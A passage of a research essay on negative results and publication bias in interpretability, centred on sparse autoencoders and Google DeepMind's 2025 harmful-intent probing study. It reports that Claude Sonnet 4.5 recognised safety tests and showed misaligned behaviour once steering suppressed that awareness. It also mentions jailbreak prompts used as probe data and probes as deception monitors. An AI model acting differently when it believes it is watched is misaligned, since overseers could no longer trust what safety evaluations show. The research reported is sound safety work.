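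They then looked at other latents, and many behaved worse. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they turned it down and prompted the model with a funeral scene, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as mentions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. When they turned up a tennis latent slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only when they turned the latent up further.

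Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. One layer had five latents with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each label. After they rescaled the activity, the matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets of phrases.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these failures, so the examples can't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found faults are a concern in a tool meant for safety-critical use. This is a persuasive argument against trusting labels without checking them, but a weaker criticism of SAEs, because some of the faults may come from the language model that wrote the labels. For example, a better label for the "coff" latent would have predicted both its activity and its effect on the funeral scene.

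### No detectable effect

A null result is stronger evidence when the test could have detected a smaller effect. In the poetry study, Jacopin first ran the whole-line experiment with one prompt and 20 lines per condition. Where the rhyme almost never appeared on its own, this sample was too small to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from zero. A larger rerun used 180 to 720 lines per condition and could detect rates of about 1% to 6%, depending on the combination. Neither experiment found a redirected rhyme, but only the rerun gives much reason to believe there was none.

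To address the objection that the transcoder might have missed the right latents, Jacopin also ran a test without one. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. While Gemma 2 2B processed one poem, Jacopin replaced its activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The model then wrote the fourth line. It switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement.

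That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. This rules out anything like Anthropic's 70% in this model under these conditions. The test could still have missed a plan that decides the rhyme in one line out of a hundred. Without the 1.4% figure, a reader would know only that the test found nothing, and the 20-line version would have found nothing either.

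### Abandoned projects

Some projects end before they produce even a null result. A team spends two months on a method, can't get it to work and moves on. The cause might be the method itself, a bug, too little computing power or a badly chosen question. Even a full account would therefore be weak evidence about whether the method works, though other teams would learn from it that somebody had tried.

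Published cases are rare almost by definition, because a team that writes a paper usually has a finding to report. The nearest example is *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem by Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026). They wanted to know how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They tried two established methods and concluded that neither could answer the question.

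They first read attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others as the model processes a sentence. A strong weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" might mean the model has connected the two. This assumes that the activations at the position of "dog" still stand for "dog" in later layers, but the team found that these activations had become mixtures of many tokens by the middle of the network. Diagrams of the weights also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the tokens' embeddings or added noise. The paper gives no figures for these attention tests, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

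The second method predicts properties that people associate with a word, such as "has fur", from the word's embedding. On one standard list of properties, the predictions scored 0.25, nearly as high as the 0.27 from predicting the list from itself. Abdelhalim and colleagues then shuffled the properties and write that the scores stayed nearly the same, but in their table the score fell to 0.10 on that list and by more than half on the other two.

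Another test in the paper provides better evidence. Replacing the correct word categories with random ones lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. This test left the other properties intact, however, so a small drop is partly what one would expect. The paper supports the modest conclusion that some of the score comes from the structure of the list, but not the stronger one that the score has nothing to do with meaning.

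The team did not answer its original question about abstraction. It could still report a different result, that both methods give convincing output even on scrambled material. A team that stopped before running those checks would have had nothing similar to report.

### Hard cases

The definition of a negative result fits single claims better than whole papers. The coffee study confirms that some latents match a concept and can steer a model, but it counts against the claim that a latent's label reliably predicts what the latent does. A tally that classified each paper as either a success or a failure would omit one of these findings.

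Whether the poetry result counts as a replication depends on that choice. An earlier paper by Jacopin described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's because it also found a single effective position, at the end of the prompt. The later paper reports the same pattern but treats the location of that position as a separate claim, which failed to replicate.

Critiques are hard to classify for a different reason. The random-transformer study made a positive finding, that certain scores don't distinguish trained networks from random ones. It is still a negative result about the scores, because researchers had used them as evidence that SAEs find meaningful concepts. The definition depends on how the method performed, regardless of whether the researchers testing it welcomed the result.

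The kind of negative result does matter for publication bias, however. Exposing a flaw in a popular tool is a discovery, so conferences have an obvious reason to want it. ICLR accepted the random-transformer study, and ICML, another leading conference, lists the paper by Korznikov and colleagues. Both cases are weak evidence about whether a team could publish after hoping an SAE would help with some task and finding that it didn't.

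Selective reporting can also exaggerate failures. A team that tried ten methods on randomised networks could publish only the three that failed, leaving readers too pessimistic about the other seven. A critique is therefore more credible when it also reports the tests the method passed, as Korznikov and colleagues did with the one SAE design that recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

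## Why failed interpretability work goes unpublished

Nobody has a full list of interpretability experiments, like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials, to compare with the published papers, so the evidence that failures go unreported is indirect. Few failures are published, and researchers have mentioned work that they or others never wrote up.

### Traces of unreported failures

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers that had found SAEs did not help on a downstream task. In one, SAE latents were worse than a model's individual neurons at disentangling geographic facts. In the other, altering SAE latents removed a model's knowledge of bioweapons less effectively than the baselines did. They found this number surprisingly low, given how many papers on SAEs had appeared. But their list of successes on downstream tasks was also short. Perhaps few people had run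 such tests, and so few failures went unpublished.

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, suggests that small studies go unnoticed, but it doesn't show publication bias, which requires that failures go unnoticed more often than successes. Someone asked why the field published so few replications. One person replied that they had repeated a well-known experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. They had removed one kind of example from the training data, seen the same behaviour, and mentioned it only in a comment on Twitter. This replication was a success, and it was not interpretability research.

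Another reply came from a researcher who had rewritten the code behind earlier interpretability papers from scratch and published the faults this exposed. In this researcher's experience, many AI safety papers contain important bugs that mostly go unnoticed. Rewriting someone else's experiment takes a long time and brings little reward, and the researcher did it mainly because the code was also useful for a software library.

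In a separate discussion, a student wrote that several well-received AI safety papers were proving hard to replicate, and that one was "mostly false". The student named none of them, because a fair public accusation would take about ten hours more work. One commenter asked for examples and, getting none, called the post indistinguishable from noise. The complaint was reasonable, since nobody can check a claim about an unnamed paper. But if the student was right, this is also how a failed replication stays hidden, because a researcher can stop believing a paper well before doing the work needed to criticize it publicly.

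When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy, a commenter thanked the team's leader for explaining it and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The commenter gave no examples and had been sceptical of this research for years.

First-hand accounts are better evidence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a failed project of his own from the company's early days. In what he calls a very casual investigation, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions, and he soon found patterns and partial explanations. When he returned to the full range of training text, his explanations failed because the components he thought he understood were also doing other things, often as their main function. He mentioned this in a forum debate about research methods, where someone planning a similar study would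 have been unlikely to find it.

In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, independent researcher BorisTheBrave (2025) published a list of failed projects. Even this list is selective, because it gives details only of projects that "still have something to say".

### Expecting rejection

Conference reviewers have an obvious reason to accept a paper whose new method beats the old ones, but a team whose SAE failed at some task has to persuade them that the result matters. Smith and colleagues did not consider their SAE findings a good fit for a paper, and the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, have said that such work is hard to publish. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. They blame rejection, the time a write-up takes, the lack of citations and funders'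 preference for positive results. They infer this from how science works in general and give no counts from AI research.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* draws on a survey by the publisher Springer Nature of 11,069 researchers from all the main disciplines, run from November 2024 to January 2025. The survey defined a "null result" as any outcome that does not confirm the hypothesis researchers hoped for, which covers most of what interpretability researchers would call negative results. Of the respondents who had obtained a null result, 68% had shared it or tried to, in some form, but only 30% had submitted one to a journal and about 17% had published one there.

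Springer Nature also surveyed 1,489 people who thought null results were important but had never tried to share their own. When asked what worried them about journals, 69% said journals were unlikely to accept such a paper, 52% didn't know where to send one, and 35% expected fewer citations.

The surveyed researchers may have been too pessimistic about publishing null results. Among the 2,119 who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results, 58% said that a journal accepted their most recent one. Other journals may have rejected some of those papers first. One physicist's group had a null result rejected three times, whereas a positive result typically took one submission. The survey has no acceptance rate for positive results to compare with the 58%, and researchers presumably submit only their more convincing null results. But even if reviewers are fair, pessimism can keep null results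 unpublished by discouraging researchers from writing them up.

These percentages are at best a rough guide for interpretability. Nearly half of the respondents worked in medicine or biology, and people who care about null results may have been more likely to respond. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and online, so not knowing which journal to choose is unlikely to stop them.

### Blaming the experimenter

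When a sparse autoencoder performs worse than a probe, the researcher may have trained it badly, chosen the wrong layer or picked the wrong latents. There is always another setting to try, so a conscientious researcher can put off concluding that the method is at fault until the project runs out of time.

Even a large published failure has drawn this objection. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one reply called it unfair to use the same layer of the model for every task. A few latents might capture a concept well at one layer and poorly at another, so a bad choice of layer would hurt a detector restricted to those latents far more than a probe that can use all the activations.

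The objection has some merit, because Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where the baselines did best. However, they made other choices that favoured the SAEs, such as using the sparsity level at which SAE probes scored highest. I doubt that any study of this size could satisfy both sides on every choice.

Researchers who doubt their own negative results are sometimes at least partly right. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering language models and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. A year later, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen, 2026) reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, given a better procedure for selecting latents. A researcher who had only the first result and didn't publish it, suspecting a poor choice of latents, would have had a point. But researchers can suspect this kind of mistake after every failure, including those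 where the method really doesn't work.

People who attempt replications have the same difficulty. One researcher who replied to the student distinguished misleading papers from those whose results are real but fragile and depend on unreported details. A failed replication looks much the same in both cases. Asking the original authors might settle it, but the student had been too busy to write to them.

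### The cost of a convincing failure

It takes many examples to show that SAEs generally don't help, but a single good example is enough to show that they can help with something. The three successes that Kantamneni and colleagues listed each studied one example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour. Their negative study needed 113 datasets and five baseline methods with ten settings each, and they repeated the core experiments on a second language model. They also varied the amount of training data in 20 steps, the balance between positive and negative examples in 19, and the share of wrong labels in 11, for as many as 5,650 combinations of dataset and condition.

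A less thorough team could have stopped sooner and published a positive result. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and a paper about any one of those tasks could have made SAEs seem better than the alternatives. But including SAE probes among the available methods made average test performance slightly worse. SAEs also looked promising at first for finding faults in datasets, until the researchers improved the simple baselines and got similar results.

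Replications can also take a lot of time. The student thought a junior researcher could tell in 10 to 25 hours how solid a typical paper was. Another commenter, whose team had tried to build on a paper about language models that learn to mislead people, said it took them far longer.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures in the file drawer was rational when finding a report of a failure took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have now reversed this. The older reasoning probably applies to a lot of interpretability work, since a team may as well rerun a test that takes two days on a small open model. It applies poorly to tests that take months. Reporting one of those failures would save other people more time than the report takes to write, but the author would do the work without getting that benefit. In Springer Nature's survey,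 26% of respondents thought that an article based on null results would not be worth the time and effort of writing it.

### Having a stake in the method

The people best equipped to test a method are often the ones who built it, and they may have spent a lot of money on it. Kantamneni and colleagues took most of their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained and released. A Stanford researcher roughly estimates that the computing needed to train it cost $210,000 to $350,000. It is tempting to believe that the next version will work after spending that much.

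Colleagues can also discourage researchers from publishing null results. In the same survey, 25% of those who had kept their null results to themselves said their co-authors or research group would not want to share them, and 21% worried about how their peers would see them. Such fears are sometimes justified, as when one physicist lost a grant for showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. But only 20% of people who had published null results reported any bad consequence, while 72% reported good ones, such as new collaborations.

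The best-known reports of failure in interpretability came from people with a large stake in the method. Senthooran Rajamanoharan led the work that introduced the type of SAE used in Gemma Scope, and co-wrote both the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's negative report. So a stake in a method doesn't always keep people quiet, and it may even make their bad news more credible. The Stanford researcher, who had worked on AxBench, complained that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until prominent insiders began to voice doubts. This is the impression of someone whose own negative evaluation was among them. If it is accurate, an outsider who found the same failure could expect less attention, and so had less reason to write it up.

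### Projects that end too soon

Newcomers do a good deal of interpretability research in fellowships and student projects that last a few months, and they need something to show when they apply for their next position. If an SAE turns out halfway through to be useless for their task, switching to another question is the sensible career move. By the time they finish the second project, nobody is paid to write up the first.

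MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, provides a rough measure of how much research is published. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the scholars who stayed on for an extension had published results in some form, and that conferences accepted 57% of those. Published results here include forum posts and code, and readers may not be able to tell from code alone that a method failed.

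The remaining quarter is an upper limit on the share of scholars who made nothing public, but a poor estimate of the share who failed. Some may still have been writing, since the follow-up took place only about five months after the programme, and not all of them worked on interpretability. The limit may also be too low if scholars with nothing to show were less likely to respond. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that only two of 17 such programmes published a response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

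### Commercial and reputational reasons

A company may not want to publish a failure even when its researchers do. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

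Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, an allegation that *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, from Sherwood News, repeats. That would be publication bias, whereas an embargo that applied equally to good and bad results would only delay papers. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

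These accounts don't mention interpretability, and DeepMind's interpretability team had published its negative SAE results the month before. A failed SAE test doesn't make Gemini look bad, so the company may have had little reason to object to publication.

Olah has said that Anthropic decides case by case what to release. It weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* explains the worry behind such policies, which is that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve. This is mainly a reason to withhold successes, because a tool that doesn't work is of little use to a competitor. If it were the only reason for secrecy, the public record would make interpretability look worse than it is.

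Anthropic's critics suspect a less admirable motive. *EIS XIII* (2024) checked its author's ten earlier predictions against the company's latest SAE paper and found the paper disappointing. It raised the concern that "safety washing", research that serves to make a company look responsible, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work does. But this is a guess about motives based on Anthropic's published work, which can't show whether the company withheld anything.

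There is no direct public evidence that any company has stopped an interpretability team from reporting a failure. In the survey, 9% of the people who had kept null results to themselves said that their institution or funder did not permit sharing, but only 4% of all respondents worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about companies.

### Failures that did appear

Interpretability researchers can publish without peer review. Many of them post on forums such as LessWrong, where DeepMind's report on SAEs appeared, and some of these posts report clearly negative results. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested three interpretability tools, including SAEs, and none beat a baseline that used only the transcript of the model's output. The researchers tried two target models and several ways to get better results from the tools before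 reporting this. Anthropic also publishes small findings in *Circuits Updates* (2025), including minor points that the team doubts it will ever turn into a paper, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Conferences have been more open to negative results than the survey suggests. ICML published negative papers on SAEs by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in 2025, and its 2026 programme includes another by Korznikov and colleagues. Reviewers at a leading conference therefore don't reject a paper merely because it is bad news for SAEs. But without a count of the negative papers ICML rejected, nobody can say whether such papers are less likely to be accepted than others.

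The accepted papers also offered reviewers more than a negative result. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for testing other researchers' methods, Korznikov and colleagues offered their random baselines as a protocol for future work, and Kantamneni and colleagues had their 113 datasets. Someone who tried an SAE on one task for three weeks without success has no comparable benchmark, protocol or set of datasets to offer.

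That person could still write a forum post, so reviewers are probably a smaller obstacle in interpretability than in the sciences that dominate the survey, while lack of time and reward is probably a larger one. A forum removes the risk of rejection, but someone still has to spend several days checking and describing an abandoned experiment.

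## Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its negative result on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a forum post. The post, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, collected short research notes that they didn't think would make a good paper but that might still help other researchers. One note compared SAEs with linear probes. The others covered training SAEs on conversations, using latents to find faults in a dataset, and stopping some latents from being active too often.

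Google DeepMind's team had already published negative results in this format. In April 2024, it released a similar set of notes that fell short of its bar for a paper, including replications and negative results. Its two main goals at the time were to build SAEs for larger models and to study how SAEs work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the collection of SAEs that the team later tested, came out that July.

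### The reason for the test

By the time of the test, the team had put a lot of work into SAEs without knowing how good they were. SAEs clearly found more structure in activations than chance would produce. But when someone typed an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for looking up latents, the active latents didn't quite match any clear explanation.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible today. They therefore looked for a downstream task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that seemed to suit SAEs. They would have been encouraged even if an SAE had only come close to a good baseline, as long as it worked in a different way.

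This reasoning assumes that a tool becomes useful gradually as it improves. A complete list of a model's concepts might be valuable even if a list missing a tenth of them was not, in which case a failure today would be weak evidence about a better SAE. Smith and colleagues partly answered this objection by saying that several important goals, such as debugging strange behaviour, probably need only a decent approximation.

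Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including out-of-distribution prompts. A linear probe on all the activations has a few thousand weights, so it can pick up many slight patterns that happen to accompany harmful prompts in the training set. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so it can pick up fewer of these patterns. If an SAE had latents for concepts like danger and violence, a sparse probe could use only those. They therefore predicted that sparse probes might do better than linear probes on out-of-distribution data, though not on data like the training set.

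### The design

The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with about nine billion parameters. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The out-of-distribution data came from other sources and included prompts that sound toxic but are harmless, which chatbots often refuse by mistake.

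Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to bypass a model's safety training. The team trained on some known jailbreaks and held out others for testing. A harmful request still counted as harmful even if the model complied, because the probe was meant to detect what the user wanted.

The team also placed harmful-sounding text inside innocent requests. One training prompt asked how many words the text contained, and one test prompt asked the model to repeat the text in capitals. A detector that reacted only to alarming words would wrongly flag these requests as harmful. In total, the team used 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples.

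The researchers chose latents for their sparse probes in two ways. In the first, they ranked latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. In the second, they fitted a probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, then refitted it without the penalty, using only the latents with nonzero weights. The two methods gave similar results.

Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt worked best among the ways of combining tokens, but using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Researchers at Anthropic had found that taking the highest activation gave SAEs a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues suspect that this method mattered less in their tests because the model had already gathered the information about harmful content at the token ending the user's turn.

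Finally, they trained a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's attempted copy of the activations. If dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i and hᵢ is that latent's activity, this probe's score is

w · x̂ + b = Σᵢ hᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant

The sum includes every active latent, each weighted by how well its direction lines up with the probe's weights w. If this probe does worse than one trained on the original activations, the SAE must have lost or distorted something useful when it reconstructed them, since the probe isn't limited to a few latents.

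### The results

| Detector | Data like the training set | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Clearly worse | Worse, but sometimes close after fine-tuning |
| Sparse probe on several latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

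The linear probe misranked about one pair in a thousand on the out-of-distribution data, and none on the training or validation data. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method did so well on a concept as complicated as harmful intent.

How badly the sparse probes did is less clear. According to the post's summary, fitting the training set took about 20 latents, and performance on out-of-distribution data was distinctly worse. According to the results section, five or more latents largely closed the gap to the linear probe, although a small gap usually remained. The two passages may use different standards for a good fit, but they leave different impressions of how far the sparse probes fell short. The post shows these scores only in charts, so readers can't easily tell which description is more accurate.

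Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.0018 on test data from the original source, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, about 27 times as much. The reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed to classify unfamiliar prompts, and tests on familiar data alone would have suggested that almost nothing was lost.

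Random variation in the test examples is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.048. If about half of the 3,850 examples were harmful, a standard formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.004 for an AUC of 0.95. The true uncertainty is larger, because many examples shared a jailbreak or another template and because SAEs vary between training runs, but it would have to be several times larger for chance to explain the drop.

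Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. After the first disappointing results, the researchers worried that this made the test unfair. They trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations, and also trained the existing ones a little further (fine-tuned them) on conversations. Both approaches helped about equally.

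Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe. It improved the SAE's reconstruction less, lowering the OOD loss only from 0.048 to 0.039. The researchers also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. Neither made a significant difference, although they acknowledge that their setup may have been too noisy to show one.

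These extra attempts could only have helped the SAEs, which still lost, so they make the negative result more convincing.

A greater limitation is that the linear probe scored 0.999, so a sparse probe could at best tie with it. The test could show that sparse probes generalise worse, which it did, but it could not have confirmed the prediction that they generalise better. A harder task, such as one where the linear probe scored 0.9, could have tested that prediction.

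### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own latent or small group of latents. They suggest four ways this assumption could be wrong.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE wouldn't produce a good sparse probe, which would be a serious limitation if the concepts people care about are generally like this. Harmful intent might also be vague and depend on the values of whoever labelled the prompts, but Smith and colleagues point out that it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

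Another possibility is that the concept is simple but the SAE learned its components badly. A latent for violence, for instance, might also activate on sports commentary and miss some kinds of violence. Fine-tuning the SAEs on more relevant text improved their performance, which fits this explanation.

The SAE may also lack some of the relevant directions, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with the latents available. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction could use every active latent and still did worse on OOD data, so the complexity of harmful intent can't be the whole problem. This result supports either missing directions or badly learned components as an explanation.

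Lastly, an SAE may represent misleading patterns as well as real ones. A latent for question marks could be as clean as a latent for violence, and if both separate the training examples, training a sparse probe won't favor the one that also works on other data. This undermines the original prediction most directly, since using few latents helps only if the probe uses the right ones.

Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly true. Better training might fix missing or badly learned concepts, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent can't be broken down into a few concepts. After seeing the results, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised a similar objection.

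### The question-mark confound

SAEs did prove useful at one point. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers looked at which latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best appeared to detect question marks. When they checked the data, they found that some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions.

A detector could therefore have scored well by treating questions as safe and instructions as dangerous, but it would have failed on harmful requests phrased as questions. The researchers found other accidental differences between the two collections, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and made the formatting consistent before running the main experiment.

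Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts from the original data and done worse on OOD data. Part of the probe's 0.999 may therefore be due to the SAEs, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. Running both kinds of probe on the uncleaned data would measure that bias.

The DeepMind team doubted, however, that SAEs were essential for finding the fault. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest, and the team thought this would probably have worked on its own data too, given more time. But it also admitted that with only linear probes, it might never have noticed the question marks without reading through the data by hand.

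An SAE used this way is a tool for studying data, and it doesn't have to be built for the model that the researchers plan to probe. Smith and colleagues suggest that someone preparing data for a large model could first check the data with a smaller model that already has SAEs.

### What the team concluded

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. It no longer expected that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand, and it speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. It also reached a positive conclusion about linear probes, which had been very accurate and needed little compute. Kramár and colleagues later found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones, so the near-perfect out-of-distribution score in this test doesn't mean that probes work well on every kind of new data.

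Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain helpful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model, and did not advise everyone to stop working on them. They wanted researchers to spend less time improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity and more time finding out what limits SAEs on downstream tasks. They found it hard to tell which flaws were fixable, but said they might return to SAEs if someone made progress on the main ones.

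The probing experiment was only one reason for the change of strategy. The post calls its results disheartening but not sufficient, and also cites other teams' failures, including in removing knowledge from models and detecting deception. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made the same point in an exchange on X that Marks copied to the forum. Nanda's view had changed because several downstream tests had failed, SAEs had shown many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering things. Nanda added that it was awkward to announce this broader change alongside a single experiment that had contributed to it.

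The team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. Nanda would have been happy with an SAE that did slightly worse than the linear probe, but thought a large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept inside the model or because the SAEs were poor.

Smith and colleagues based part of their argument on how few successes had been reported. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. This inference is reasonable, and publication bias probably strengthens it. Successes are more likely to be published than failures, so a shortage of published successes is stronger evidence than a shortage of published failures would be. It would be weaker evidence if few people had tested SAEs against baselines.

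LessWrong's curators promoted the post. In a note, the curator praised the team for reporting negative results, explaining the deeper change of view behind them, and judging well how far to go.

### The team's later strategy

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up its aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to problems it thought would matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team now wanted to judge its work by performance on objective tasks, which it called "proxy tasks". These are closer to downstream tasks than to proxy metrics such as reconstruction error.

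The post uses SAEs as its main cautionary example. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mostly by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team later thought it had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how a somewhat lower error would affect what an SAE could do. It learned much more from the failed prediction about out-of-distribution data.

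A test at Anthropic reinforced this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which made the model less likely to act as if it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering method, although the DeepMind team would have expected in 2024 that they would make such a task easier.

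In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given around the same time, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but lost to linear probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team's written account includes a counterexample in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they still lost on English-only data.

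In a companion post on promising research areas, Google DeepMind listed SAEs as one of several ways to come up with explanations for a model's behaviour. It recommended probes as a first check for deception or sabotage, because running them all the time takes little compute.

The new strategy could reduce some kinds of selective reporting and increase others. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, which should make weak baselines rarer. It also recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and moving on if nothing promising turns up. This is a sensible use of time, but it will produce many small abandoned projects that researchers have little reason to write up.

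The team also accepts that researchers may have an idea first and then choose a task to validate it. Such a task can still be a real test, but readers would need to know how many other tasks the researchers had considered.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later that month, the team released a much larger collection of SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation.

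Google DeepMind's forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority for the team and offers the collection as a tool for other researchers. In the accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) are more interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour than in inventing new SAE designs.

The team applied some of the March notes to the new SAEs. It built the chat versions by training an SAE on ordinary text and then fine-tuning it on conversations, as it had advised. It also reused a method for handling latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning.

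The usual sparsity penalty for this type of SAE counts how many latents are active, so it controls only their average frequency. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and 10 are active on a typical token. The penalty is the same whether every latent is active on 1% of tokens, or ten latents are active on half of tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5% each. In March, Smith and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the square of each latent's frequency, which penalizes the second arrangement more.

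They weren't sure this was an improvement, since it might only split one meaningless latent into several less frequent ones. The team hadn't considered its note worth a paper, but for its next major release, McDougall and colleagues combined a strong version of the idea with other changes and eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

The technical paper evaluates the new SAEs on reconstruction, how often latents are active, and automated interpretability scores. These results do not show that the new SAEs would do better at detecting harmful intent. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and it lists finding downstream tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

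The company's public announcement is more optimistic than the forum post. It compares the tools to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are thinking about, and says that an improved training technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts. It doesn't mention the failed test or that the team made SAE research a lower priority, so someone who read only the announcement would not learn that the team had doubts. A company has little reason to advertise a tool's weaknesses when releasing it.

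Other groups have continued to build SAEs for Google's models. Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) lists a set that Decode Research released for Gemma 4 in May 2026.

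## A positive result on sparse autoencoder probes that its authors reversed

A few months before Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative study of SAE probes, they had reported in a forum post that the probes were useful. Both versions are public and the team has explained what changed their minds, so readers can trace how a positive result entered the literature and what it took to overturn it.

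### Anthropic's study of bioweapon prompts

Researchers at Anthropic had tried something similar in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built detectors for prompts about biological weapons, some using a model's raw activations and others using SAE latents. They trained the detectors on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one set written by people.

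On the synthetic sets, the SAE latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, provided the detector used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling, and the raw activations did slightly better than the latents in the larger of the two models. The latents did best on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the raw activations.

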